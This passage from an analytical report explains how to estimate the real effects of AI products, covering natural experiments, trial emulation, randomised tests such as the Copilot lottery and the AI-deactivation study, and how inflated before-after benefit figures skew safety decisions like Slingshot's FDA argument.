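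In the Alibaba trial, which used random assignment and a newer model, the agents with the lowest customer ratings beforehand also improved most, and the ratings of the top fifth fell. The average effects look much smaller than 15%, but the earlier estimate wasn't necessarily inflated. The earlier agents dealt with longer, more technical problems for business customers, and issues per hour is a different measure from chat length. The Alibaba agents also used the assistant's suggestions in fewer than a third of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them shortened chats by 4.1%, about four times the effect of having access. Customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days, so the higher ratings don't mean that more problems stayed solved.

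Staggered roll-outs can mislead analysts when a team that already has the assistant serves as the comparison group for a team that has just received it. Researchers understood this problem only recently. Suppose team A gets a scribe in January and saves two minutes a day that month, then four in February as it gets used to the software. Team B gets the scribe in February and saves two minutes a day. Both teams improved by two minutes a day between January and February, so comparing them makes the scribe seem to have had no effect on team B. The standard regression for this kind of data makes some of these comparisons automatically. He and colleagues avoided them by fitting their model only to months without Cursor. They then used the model to predict each project's output without Cursor and subtracted the prediction from the actual output.

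### Outages and bans

In a natural experiment, an outside event determines who has access. If a chatbot's servers fail, the affected users lose access regardless of how they were doing. Researchers can then compare them with people who kept access, provided that nothing else affected only one of the groups at the same time.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned late that month. Two research teams studied how the ban affected Italian programmers' public activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported a large drop in output within weeks of the ban. A year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that version, covering more users and reaching a different conclusion.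 *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) looked at a longer period.

| Analysis | Who was compared | Effect of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 users in Italy and other European countries | Output about 50% lower for two business days, then a recovery |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, four working days before and after | No systematic effect on experienced users' overall output; less experienced users about 10% more likely to be active for two business days |
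| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months | Productivity 6.4% lower |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured and over how long. The later version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper records only whether someone did any work on GitHub that day, while Bonabi and colleagues combine new projects, commits and proposed changes into one measure. Bonabi and colleagues reasonably argue that a few days are too short to show effects on software projects, but a longer period gives other events in Italy more time to affect the result.

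The ban also didn't cut programmers off from AI completely. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and GitHub's own coding assistant kept working. Many programmers in the sample had probably never used ChatGPT, so even a 6.4% drop in output looks large. If a third of them used it, the average user would have lost about 19% of their output. Bonabi and colleagues checked for workarounds and concluded that they hardly affected the estimate. Even so, the three analyses are better evidence of how much the answer depends on the method than of ChatGPT's effect.

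Like a deactivation experiment, an outage measures only the effect of stopping. *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work*, a summary by Business Data Solutions (2026), reports that the support agents' learning persisted when the AI was down. Comparing agents' work during an outage with their work the day before will understate the tool's benefit if they keep some of what they learned, and may overstate it if they have come to depend on the tool.

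Natural experiments also need data from before and after the event. When Slingshot withdrew Ash from Britain, researchers could have compared British users with American users who kept the app, if they had symptom scores for both groups from both periods. But few of the former British users answered even one survey.

### Imitating a trial with records

Many mistakes in comparing users with non-users come from decisions that nobody could make in a real trial. Target trial emulation is a way to avoid them. Researchers write down the trial they would have run if they could, then imitate each part of it with existing records. A hospital that wants to evaluate a scribe might do it like this:

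| Part of the trial | The trial the hospital would have run | The imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Doctors who have never had a scribe and see patients every week | The same, according to the records on 1 March |
| Assignment | Chance decides who gets a licence on 1 March | Doctors who got a licence on 1 March, matched with similar doctors who didn't |
| Start of follow-up | 1 March for everyone | 1 March for everyone |
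| Outcome | Minutes a day spent on notes over 12 weeks | The same, from computer logs |
| Analysis | Everyone as assigned | Everyone who got a licence, including those who gave up on the scribe |

The start date and the last row prevent survivorship bias, a common error. The logs in the Hawaiian scribe pilot, for example, covered only doctors who went on to use the software for at least 60% of their notes. No trial could assign people to that group on the first day, because nobody would know yet who would belong to it. Comparing only those doctors with non-users would therefore introduce the bias.

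Writing down the trial doesn't make the doctors with a licence similar to those without one. Researchers can detect remaining differences with negative-control outcomes, which the tool can't affect but the suspected differences between users and non-users probably would. Any outcome from before the tool arrived qualifies. If the worry is that a chatbot's users look after themselves better than non-users, the number of dental visits might also qualify. If the chatbot then appears to increase dental visits, the estimate reflects a difference between the people. Finding no such effect is weaker evidence that the groups are similar, because users could still differ in something that affects mood but not dental visits.

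Sensitivity analysis asks how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the result. In the simplest case, with one hidden trait that people either have or lack,

error = effect of the trait on the outcome × difference in how common the trait is.

Suppose that doctors who are determined to leave on time spend 20% less time in the records, and that 60% of scribe users are like this but only 20% of their matches. The error would be 20% × 0.4 = 8%, nearly all of the 8.5% difference in Chicago. If only 30% of scribe users were like this, the error would be 2%. Neither the trait nor its frequency is recorded, so readers have to judge which case is more plausible. Larger differences are harder to explain this way. To explain a 50% difference by itself, a trait would have to change the outcome by at least 50%, even if every user had it and no non-user did.

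### How often these methods recover a trial's result

Researchers can test these methods on a programme that had a randomised trial. They keep the trial's treatment group, replace its control group with people from outside the trial, and check whether the estimated effect matches the trial's result.

The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American job training programme for people with very poor prospects, including former prisoners and mothers on welfare. Imbens and Xu describe the results. In the trial, training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the control groups with people from national surveys and tried several statistical adjustments, including difference-in-differences. The estimates varied widely, and many suggested that training had greatly reduced earnings. Overlap was poor, since the men in the trial had earned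 about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the two main survey groups had earned about $14,000 and $19,000.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got much closer to the trial's result by using propensity scores to discard survey respondents who didn't resemble the trainees. They did this for a subset of the men whose earlier earnings were on record. Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data and found that modern methods mostly agree once the trainees and the comparison group overlap well. But the methods also tend to find an "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before it took place. Agreement between the methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right, since they all make the same assumption about unmeasured differences.

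Better data may not be enough either. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 randomised trials of Facebook advertising campaigns to check estimates made by comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. The data included 500 million observations of users and detailed records of what they did. In half of the trials, every method's estimate of how much the ads had increased purchases was wrong by a factor of three, and usually too high. Gordon and colleagues calculated that, for some campaigns, a missing variable would have to explain more than all the variables they had combined to correct the estimates.

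Non-random estimates were no more accurate in *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), a follow-up with 663 trials. For outcomes late in the buying process, such as purchases, the median increase in the trials was 6%, and the median error of the non-random estimates was 62 percentage points. According to an earlier draft by Gordon and Moakler (2022), the data included more than 5,000 characteristics of each user. Advertising is an especially hard case because Facebook's software is designed to show ads to the people most likely to buy. An AI company that promotes its assistant to the customers most likely to enjoy it would create a similar problem.

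The test most similar to a workplace AI product is probably the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020, *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*). The University of Illinois randomly offered 3,300 of 4,834 employees a programme of health screening and classes, and 56% of those completed the first step. Jones and colleagues then ignored the control group and compared participants with employees who were offered the programme but didn't take part, adjusting for many characteristics.

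| Outcome in the first year | Participants compared with non-participants, adjusted | Effect of taking part, from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $103.80 lower | $52.30 higher (not significant) |
| Took part in a local running event | 2.4 percentage points more likely | 1.1 percentage points less likely (not significant) |

The trial's estimate for spending is imprecise, with a standard error of $59.40, but its 99% confidence interval excludes a saving of $103.80. A negative control would have revealed the problem, because in the year before the programme began, the future participants already spent $115.30 a month less than the others and were 8.9 percentage points more likely to have taken part in the running event.

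Difference-in-differences would have done better here. After the programme started, the unadjusted gap in spending was $138.20 a month. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves a saving of only about $23, well within the trial's margin of error. The method works in this case because the participants were healthier all along and hadn't joined after an unusually expensive month.

Non-random comparisons only partly explain why earlier studies of wellness programmes found larger benefits. The Illinois study's confidence intervals exclude 94 of 112 earlier estimates for medical spending and absence from work, including 21 of the 22 that came from randomised trials. Jones and colleagues found signs that journals were more likely to publish studies that reported savings.

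### When a non-random comparison deserves trust

How people got the tool matters more than how many users there are or how sophisticated the statistics are. Facebook had hundreds of millions of observations and still got the wrong answer, because the reason someone saw an ad was closely related to whether they would buy. A comparison is most credible when researchers know why some people got the tool first and that reason, such as a server fault or a trainer's timetable, has little to do with how they would have fared without it. A company that controls the timetable could go further and randomize the order.

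The evidence is also stronger when both groups were measured many times before the tool arrived, in the same way and without relying on users' opinions. Researchers can then easily subtract a steady difference between the groups and see any dip just before adoption. The effect should also be large compared with the errors that negative controls and sensitivity analysis reveal. By these standards, even if the doctors volunteered, as most did in the comparison of five health systems, years of computer logs can provide reasonably good evidence that a scribe saves 15 minutes a day, but not that it saves one minute.

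At the other extreme, a company that makes a mental health chatbot usually first measures users' mood on the day they download the app, often at a low point. It has no earlier scores to show the dip, and usually none for people who felt equally bad but didn't download the app. Matching on age, sex and medication can't make up for this, because the data don't include why users looked for help that week.

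## Randomised tests of products already in use

If a company randomises who gets its mental health chatbot, it can measure the chatbot's effect without knowing why each user looked for help that week. Once most potential users have the product, it is too late to randomise access to it. But the company can still randomise who gets a new version first, who sees a certain feature, or who is invited to use it. Outside researchers can also pay a random group of users to stop using the product.

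| What researchers randomise | What they can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| When people get access | What the tool does for people in their first months with it | The comparison ends when the control group gets the tool |
| Whether one feature appears | What the feature adds to the rest of the product | The product as a whole could still be useless or harmful |
| Who gets an invitation | What the tool does for people who use it only if invited | The invitation may have effects of its own |
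| Which tasks allow AI | Whether AI helps with a particular kind of task | Using AI on one task can affect the others |
| Which people have AI | How AI changes a person's work as a whole | The trial needs more people, and colleagues may share the tool |
| Which users stop | What current users gain or lose by stopping for a while | Stopping is different from never having started |

### Delayed access

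A shortage makes it easy to justify delaying some users' access. When Microsoft launched Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into its office software, each firm could buy at most 300 licences. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a lottery for some of those licences among 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Over six months, workers who won a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than those who didn't. The average before the trial was 11.7 hours. Time in meetings did not change significantly. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, but the times came from software logs.

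Such lotteries can be cheap. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance. One pointed out that companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once anyway, so they could let academics help decide the order.

The comparison lasts only as long as the control group waits. Six months may be enough to measure time spent on email, but not to find out whether people slowly forget how to write a difficult letter themselves. Employers may also be unwilling to make their most important staff wait. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the lottery because everyone in it had only a 50% chance of a licence. For an established product, delayed access is possible only with new customers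 and new versions, and delaying a new version measures only what the upgrade adds.

### Withholding one feature

Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, with many of its search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, withheld these summaries without Google's help. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension hid the summaries for two weeks and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

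On searches that would normally produce a summary, people without summaries clicked on an average of 0.61 links to other websites, compared with 0.38 among people who saw them. The summaries therefore reduced clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% according to the researchers' later account for ProMarket. On searches that don't produce a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often. These searches serve as a negative control because the extension changed nothing on those pages.

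Both groups rated their search experience about the same. Over 95% of people had noticed no change or weren't sure, so, unusually for a trial of AI, expectations about AI are unlikely to have influenced the ratings. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries divert traffic from websites without measurably improving users' experience. But people without summaries had to click on 60% more links on the affected searches, and a general rating two weeks later could easily miss a few seconds lost each time. It would also miss wrong answers that users believed. Measuring how long people take to find a correct answer would provide better evidence.

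Randomly withholding or imposing a feature works best when users hardly notice the change. The extension sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Many people in the group removed the extension or found a way around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat this group's results as exploratory.

Testing a product's features one at a time doesn't measure the benefit of the whole product. Suppose a coding assistant offers autocomplete and a chat window, and programmers can use either to write routine code. If the company hides one, they switch to the other and lose almost nothing. Separate tests would suggest that each feature is almost worthless, although hiding both might slow the programmers down.

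### Randomised invitations

If a company doesn't want to take anything away, it can encourage a random half of its customers to use the product. Suppose 60% of the customers who get an invitation use a well-being chatbot, compared with 40% of the others. Two months later, average well-being is 0.04 standard deviations higher in the invited group. That is the effect of the invitation. The effect of using the chatbot, for the people whom the invitation persuaded, is

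0.04 / (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.2 standard deviations.

To see why, divide each group by how its members respond to an invitation. About 40% would use the chatbot with or without one, and another 40% wouldn't use it either way. The invitation makes no difference to them, so the remaining 20% must account for the whole gain. For the group's average to rise by 0.04, theirs must rise by 0.2. (This assumes that the invitation doesn't put anyone off.)

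The calculation is valid only if the invitation affects well-being solely by getting people to use the chatbot. If it also reminds people to get enough sleep, and the reminder itself raises everyone's well-being by 0.02, only the other 0.02 comes from the chatbot. The true effect of use is 0.1, half the estimate. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any such error by five. A plain invitation is less likely to affect well-being directly, but it persuades fewer people to use the chatbot, so any error is multiplied by a larger number. The result also doesn't apply to the 40% who would have used the chatbot anyway, who may benefit more or less than the people who needed an invitation.

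Dillon and colleagues treat the Copilot lottery similarly, because winning a licence didn't oblige anyone to use it. About 10% of the winners never did, and the average winner used it in 41% of the weeks. The researchers estimate that people whom the lottery led to use Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours a week on email. Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 implies that the lottery raised the share of these regular users by about 36 percentage points.

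The 3.6-hour estimate may be too high. People who used Copilot in a third of the weeks could also have saved time, which the calculation attributes to regular users. The 1.3-hour estimate doesn't depend on the definition of regular use, and it includes people who ignored their licences.

### Assigning tasks or people

METR's first coding trial randomised tasks instead of people. If it had given AI to eight of its 16 developers and compared them with the other eight, the result would have depended heavily on who was in which group. Instead, it mainly compared each developer's work with AI to their own work without it. But a developer who learns something from AI on Monday may apply it to a task without AI on Tuesday, which makes the AI look less useful than it is. Developers can also withhold tasks from the trial, as they did in METR's later experiment.

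Tasks can also compete for a person's attention. Customer service agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that the top-rated agents spent longer away from a chat when they used the AI assistant in it. If Alibaba had randomised chats, using the assistant in one chat could have changed how much attention agents gave to their control chats. Alibaba randomised agents instead. Most of its agents work alone at home, so those without the assistant probably learned little from those who had it.

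Researchers also have to randomise people when they study something that builds up over time, such as knowledge. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. They then tested the students without AI, both immediately and a week later. The essays alone couldn't have shown how much the students had learned, because AI could have written the best parts.

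If colleagues share documents and advice, it may be better to randomise whole teams. This takes more people, because teammates tend to have similar results. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the size of a team and *ρ* is the correlation between teammates' results. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 45% more people.

### Two weeks without AI

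In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. Between May and July 2026, 306 of them, chosen at random, had to give up AI assistants for two weeks, and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether participants had sent messages from their ChatGPT accounts on any device.

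The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported more in-person contact (by 0.18) and more social support (by 0.10). There was no significant effect on emotional state, general well-being or time spent working. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

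An effect of 0.10 is small. If two groups differ by that much, a randomly chosen member of the less lonely group has about a 53% chance of being less lonely than a randomly chosen member of the other. But even a small effect on loneliness could matter when so many people use the product.

Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, so those who gave it up for two weeks may have paid more attention to their social lives or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The one-day break for controls was meant to reduce this problem, but one day is a small sacrifice. There is some reason to doubt the self-reports. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the controls did, but ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. These records varied a lot, so they don't prove the reports were wrong. Emotional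 state didn't improve, which is also somewhat reassuring, since people who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported better moods as well.

In the two-week group, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the controls, perhaps because the bonus for going without AI was $80 for two weeks and only $5.71 for one day. If the people who left the two-week group did as well as those who stayed, the 82 missing controls would need to have improved by roughly 0.4 standard deviations more than the remaining controls to cancel the 0.10 difference. That is possible, but it would be a large gap. The experiment also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it can't show what happens to people who value it more.

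Reversing the result gives the effect of two more weeks of AI on people who already use it. The effect of having started to use it could be larger or smaller. People who expect to get AI back in two weeks can put off the tasks they need it for, which hides some of its benefit. But someone who hasn't written a report alone for a year may struggle more than if they had never had help, which exaggerates the benefit. Friendships that faded over two years of heavy use may not recover in two weeks, so the experiment could understate the social harm. Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. This could mean the effect builds up, but early adopters may differ from other users in other ways.

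We learn little from the experiment about the main benefit these people wanted from AI. They worked about the same number of hours without it, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how much they got done. The researchers still argue that deactivation experiments will become more necessary as people who have never used AI become rare.

### How many people a trial needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

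*n* = 15.7 / *d*²,

where *d* is the true difference in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which raises the 15.7 to 26.6. It allows a less strict threshold for direct replications and for very large trials registered in advance.

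| True difference | People per group, threshold 0.05 | People per group, threshold 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 670 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,660 |
| 0.04 | 9,810 | 16,640 |

The last row applies to the invitation example. The chatbot's effect on the people who were persuaded is 0.2, but the researchers have to detect a difference of 0.04 between the two whole groups, which takes 25 times as many people. A company with a million users can easily send that many invitations, but getting answers from nearly 20,000 people without uneven dropout is harder.

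The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants. A trial with 55 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.53 standard deviations. The guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better estimate, and describe this range as conservative. It seems optimistic for everyday products, given that two weeks without AI changed loneliness by only 0.10.

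Measuring participants before a trial reduces how many it needs. If their starting scores correlate at 0.7 with their final scores, adjusting for them cuts the required sample by 0.7², or about half. Repeated surveys can reduce it further. This is probably how Zhao and colleagues found a significant effect of 0.10, although they had recruited only enough people to detect an effect of 0.3. Their p-value was 0.028, so the result is suggestive by the guidelines' stricter threshold and needs a larger replication.

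### Other chatbots, new models and the choice of comparator

Almost anyone can open a chatbot, so the control group can use AI too, whereas controls in a drug trial usually can't get the drug. If 90% of the AI group and 50% of the controls use equally good AI, the trial measures only 40% of the effect of using it. An effect of 0.2 would then appear as 0.08, and the trial would need about six times as many people to detect it. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they monitor the controls, block AI sites or lend out restricted laptops. Some proposed an "amnesty" at the end, when people can admit to using AI without penalty. In the Copilot trial, both groups could use ChatGPT, so the 1.3 hours is the effect of adding Copilot to the tools workers already had.

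The product may also change during the trial. One practitioner reported that a model began to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its study. If an update reaches the whole AI group at once, the comparison with the controls remains fair, but the result is an average over two versions of the product. The problem is more serious if only some participants get the update. In a trial with delayed access, people who start later may get a better model, and researchers could mistake its effect for a difference between early and late users. A company can avoid this by keeping one version available for the whole trial, though its customers may be using another by the time the results appear.

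Users also change over time. A practitioner at an AI company expected complete novices to gain little from AI at first and more after six months of practice.

A trial's result also depends on what the controls have instead. One practitioner said of AI's measured effect that "it's always relative to something".

| What the controls have | What the difference shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
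| No help | Whether the assistant is better than nothing | Whether a simpler tool would do as well |
| Web search | What the assistant adds to looking things up | Whether it is better than asking someone |
| Help from a person | Whether the assistant can replace that person | Whether either of them helps |
| An older model | What the upgrade adds | Whether either model helps |

Web search now often includes AI. In the trial by Agarwal and Sen, about 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview, so researchers who want controls to search without AI have to hide the summaries. A comparison with web search can also be hard to interpret when the task is too easy. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten beginners a standard laboratory task. With two attempts and some help from experts, four of the five with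 ChatGPT and three of the five with only the web completed it. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot was too small to show whether ChatGPT made a difference. A task that most controls can do also leaves little room for AI to help.

A claim of benefit that doesn't specify what the assistant is compared with could be true for a lonely person with nobody to talk to and false for a company that already pays for another AI assistant.

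### What a credible claim of benefit reports

The guidelines contain 33 recommendations and a template for stating a result in one sentence. The template covers the people, the AI they were assigned, the outcome, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. For example, among American ChatGPT users who would give up AI for $40 a week, being assigned to go two weeks without it reduced reported loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, compared with one day without it. This is a narrower claim than "AI makes people lonely", and a full version would add the confidence interval. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines leads to better studies, as the paper acknowledges, but most of the recommendations come from fields with long experience of trials.

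Readers should also be able to compare the trial with its original plan. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), the public registration of Agarwal and Sen's trial, lists a target of about 1,500 participants, but 1,065 took part. The shortfall may only mean that recruitment was difficult, but without the registration readers would not know to ask about it.

When a company leaves something out, it can often still make a weaker claim.

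| What a credible claim reports | What the company can still claim without it |
|---|---|
| A randomly assigned control group | Users improved, for whatever reason |
| What the controls used, including other AI | The product did better than some unknown alternative |
| Who could take part and who refused | The product helped the people in this trial |
| Results for everyone assigned, with dropout in each group | Among people who stayed, those with the product did better |
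| An outcome that doesn't depend on users' opinions, if the claim is about speed or skill | Users believe that they are faster or more skilled |
| The size of the effect, with a confidence interval | The product probably had some effect |
| A main outcome and sample size chosen in advance | The result is promising enough to test again |
| The model version and the length of the trial | Some version of the product helped for some time |

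## How inflated benefit claims affect safety decisions

A company with only before-after data can truthfully say that its users improved. It needs to know how many of them improved because of its product before it can claim that the product's benefits outweigh the risks.

### The decision rule

Many safety decisions follow a simple rule: release a product, or leave it unrestricted, if its net benefit outweighs the harm it does, with the harm weighted by how serious it is. In symbols,

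release if *B* > *w* × *H*.

*B* is the number of people who improve because of the product, *H* is the number it seriously harms, and *w* is the number of improvements the decision-maker would give up to prevent one serious harm. The choice of *w* is a moral judgement that research can't settle. Researchers can estimate *B* and *H*, but a before-after study will usually overestimate *B*.

Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people who use a mental health chatbot improve, and 280 of those 400 would have improved without it. The chatbot seriously harms 2 of every 1,000. The company is considering a safeguard that would halve the harm but turn away 5% of users.

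| Per 1,000 users | Using the before-after figure | Using the net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements credited to the chatbot | 400 | 120 |
| Improvements lost by turning away 5% | 20 | 6 |
| Serious harms prevented | 1 | 1 |
| Decision if one harm is worth 10 improvements | Reject the safeguard | Accept it |

The before-after figure makes any safeguard that turns people away seem to prevent more than three times as many improvements as it does. In this example, the safeguard becomes worth having once more than 200 of the 400 would have improved anyway. That is realistic, since by week eight of the Therabot trial the waitlist had improved 53% as much as the users. The trial's figure compares average scores rather than counts of people, but if 53% of the 400 would have improved anyway, the safeguard would prevent about 9.4 improvements and only just be worth having.

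The inflated benefit figure matters less for the decision to release the chatbot here, because the two harms count as 20 improvements, and both 400 and 120 are well above that. But if each harm were a death, a decision-maker might set *w* at 100. The two harms would then count as 200 improvements, so the chatbot would pass on the before-after figure of 400 and fail on the true figure of 120.

The example assumes that the people turned away would have benefited as much as everyone else. It also ignores where they go next. After Ash withdrew from Britain, for instance, many former users turned to general-purpose AI. If people who are turned away get the same help from another chatbot, the safeguard prevents fewer than 6 improvements. But they may meet the same danger there, in which case the safeguard also prevents less harm than the company would estimate from its own records.

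### Slingshot's argument to the FDA

On 6 November 2025, a committee of outside experts met online to advise the FDA on generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) lists 16 public presentations. Derrick Hull, who leads research and development at Slingshot and led the Ash pilot, gave one of them.

Slingshot AI's slides, on the FDA's website, list four changes among Ash users over ten weeks. Loneliness decreased for 72% of users, 75% felt more socially connected, 50% added another outing each week, and users gained one new relationship they could rely on. The slides give no comparison group. The last slide reads "Benefits of access outweigh residual, low risk". Hull asked the committee to endorse that conclusion and to recommend that the FDA keep such products under "enforcement discretion", meaning it doesn't enforce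 its medical device rules against them.

The conclusion comes from applying the decision rule with the whole before-after change as *B*. Some of that change would probably have happened without Ash. In the trial of the well-being app Flourish, loneliness also fell among students who didn't have the app. Hull also said that the 28% of users whose loneliness didn't decrease stayed at their initial level. It would be surprising if nobody's score got worse in ten weeks, because questionnaire answers fluctuate. Perhaps the percentages describe groups of users sorted by a statistical model.

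The slides don't measure *H* either. They describe Ash's safeguards, such as labels, reminders to take a break and referrals to crisis services, and give examples of Ash handling delicate messages better than an unnamed AI. In one, a user who has just lost a job and a partner asks for the tallest building in Chicago. The other AI names it, while Ash asks whether the user is safe. A few examples chosen by the company show what Ash can do, but not how often it fails. The pilot's check for missed crises is better evidence, but it can't show whether talking to Ash made anyone worse.

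Slingshot's conclusion could be true, but the slides lack the two numbers needed to support it. *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that outside experts considered the pilot an important step forward but said it had many limitations, and that its safety tests were less comprehensive than the company implied.

### The argument from unmet need

Speaking for Slingshot AI, Hull began with the number of Americans who lack support and argued that a chatbot can reach people anywhere, when they need it, at a low price. The FDA (2025) acknowledged this need, telling the committee that the US has a mental health crisis and too few providers, and that new devices may help fill the gap.

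Unmet need makes an effective product more valuable, but it isn't evidence that a product is effective. If the chatbot in the example reaches a million people instead of a thousand, it produces 120,000 improvements and 2,000 serious harms, both a thousand times as many as before. If the true net benefit is zero, wider access only adds harm. Omer Liran, an FDA adviser, accepted that something is better than nothing, "but only if the benefits outweigh the risks" (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*).

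The argument is stronger as a claim about which comparison to use. Someone who can't see a therapist loses nothing if a chatbot is worse than therapy, so the relevant control group for them is people who get no help. Caroline Pearson, whose institute reviews digital health products, told the committee that digital tools show the greatest benefit for people who aren't getting other care. But people without care also recover naturally, so a before-after study still overstates the benefit for them. The Ash pilot also showed that some users do have other care. If a chatbot leads some people to give up a treatment that works, it could leave them worse off overall.

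### What the FDA's advisers wanted

The FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who aren't in therapy, and to say what evidence would show that its benefits outweigh its risks. The advisers were not judging Ash, which Slingshot sells as a wellness product rather than a treatment.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the advisers felt waitlists, the control used in most chatbot trials, "may not be ideal". In the FDA's transcript, the neurologist Ray Dorsey argued that using a waitlist will make the product look more effective than it is. He suggested giving the control group a basic app with advice such as taking exercise, and the other group the same app with a chatbot added, so that people wouldn't necessarily know which group they were in. This would keep the two groups'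 expectations equal only if people without the chatbot didn't realise that they were missing the main feature.

*A New Mental Health Rx?* (McKay, 2025) reports that the psychiatrist John Torous wanted several comparisons, including a mindfulness app and a chatbot that talks about the weather. The UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice used a similar control, a conversation about hobbies.

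Another adviser, the psychologist Jessica Jackson, asked for trials that exclude as few people as possible. This matters for *H* as well as *B*. The Ash pilot excluded people with active suicidal thoughts or psychotic disorders, who may be the most likely to come to harm. It is reasonable to exclude them for their own protection, but a low rate of harm in the study may then not hold for a product that anyone can download.

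Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research think tank and spoke as a member of the public, pointed out that many trials of new medical devices still have no control group. She said control groups are especially important for depression and stress, which come and go without treatment.

The meeting produced no firm standard. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app maker's website, reports that by late September 2026 the FDA had authorised no generative AI product for a mental health condition and had published no guidance on the subject.

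### Rules for evidence of benefit

In the US, the evidence a company needs depends on what it says its product is for. The FDA requires well-controlled clinical trials for existing digital treatments that patients use alongside their usual care. Its staff told the committee that these trials are typically randomised and double-blind, so neither participants nor researchers know who has the real product. Low-risk wellness apps don't need FDA review. A company can therefore avoid the trials by not claiming that its app treats anything, and then cite the app's benefits as a reason to leave it unregulated.

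Advertising law partly closes this gap because it also covers health claims about wellness products. The Federal Trade Commission requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for such claims, which generally means randomised controlled trials under its 2022 guidance. But advertising law covers only what a company tells consumers, not what it argues at a regulator's hearing.

Doctors in Germany can prescribe approved health apps, and public insurers pay for them. To keep an app on the approved list, a company has to provide a comparative study showing that using the app is better than not using it. In England, NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, wants apps that treat a condition to be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, and it accepts some studies without random assignment. An app that beats no treatment but not existing care could therefore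 meet Germany's requirement but not NICE's. Slingshot's four figures would not meet either requirement because they don't estimate how users would have fared without Ash.

### How AI developers weigh benefits

Developers of general-purpose models apply a similar rule to much larger risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing Risk Reports that give its reasoning on whether the risks of its models are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world".

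The policy's industry-wide recommendations list dangerous capabilities, such as helping people with basic training make biological weapons, and call for developers to give a strong argument that catastrophic misuse won't become significantly more likely. They set no comparable standard for evidence of benefit. Anthropic (2026) has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

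An inflated benefit matters even when the harm is an unlikely catastrophe. If a developer accepts a risk whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, then

highest acceptable probability = benefit / size of the catastrophe.

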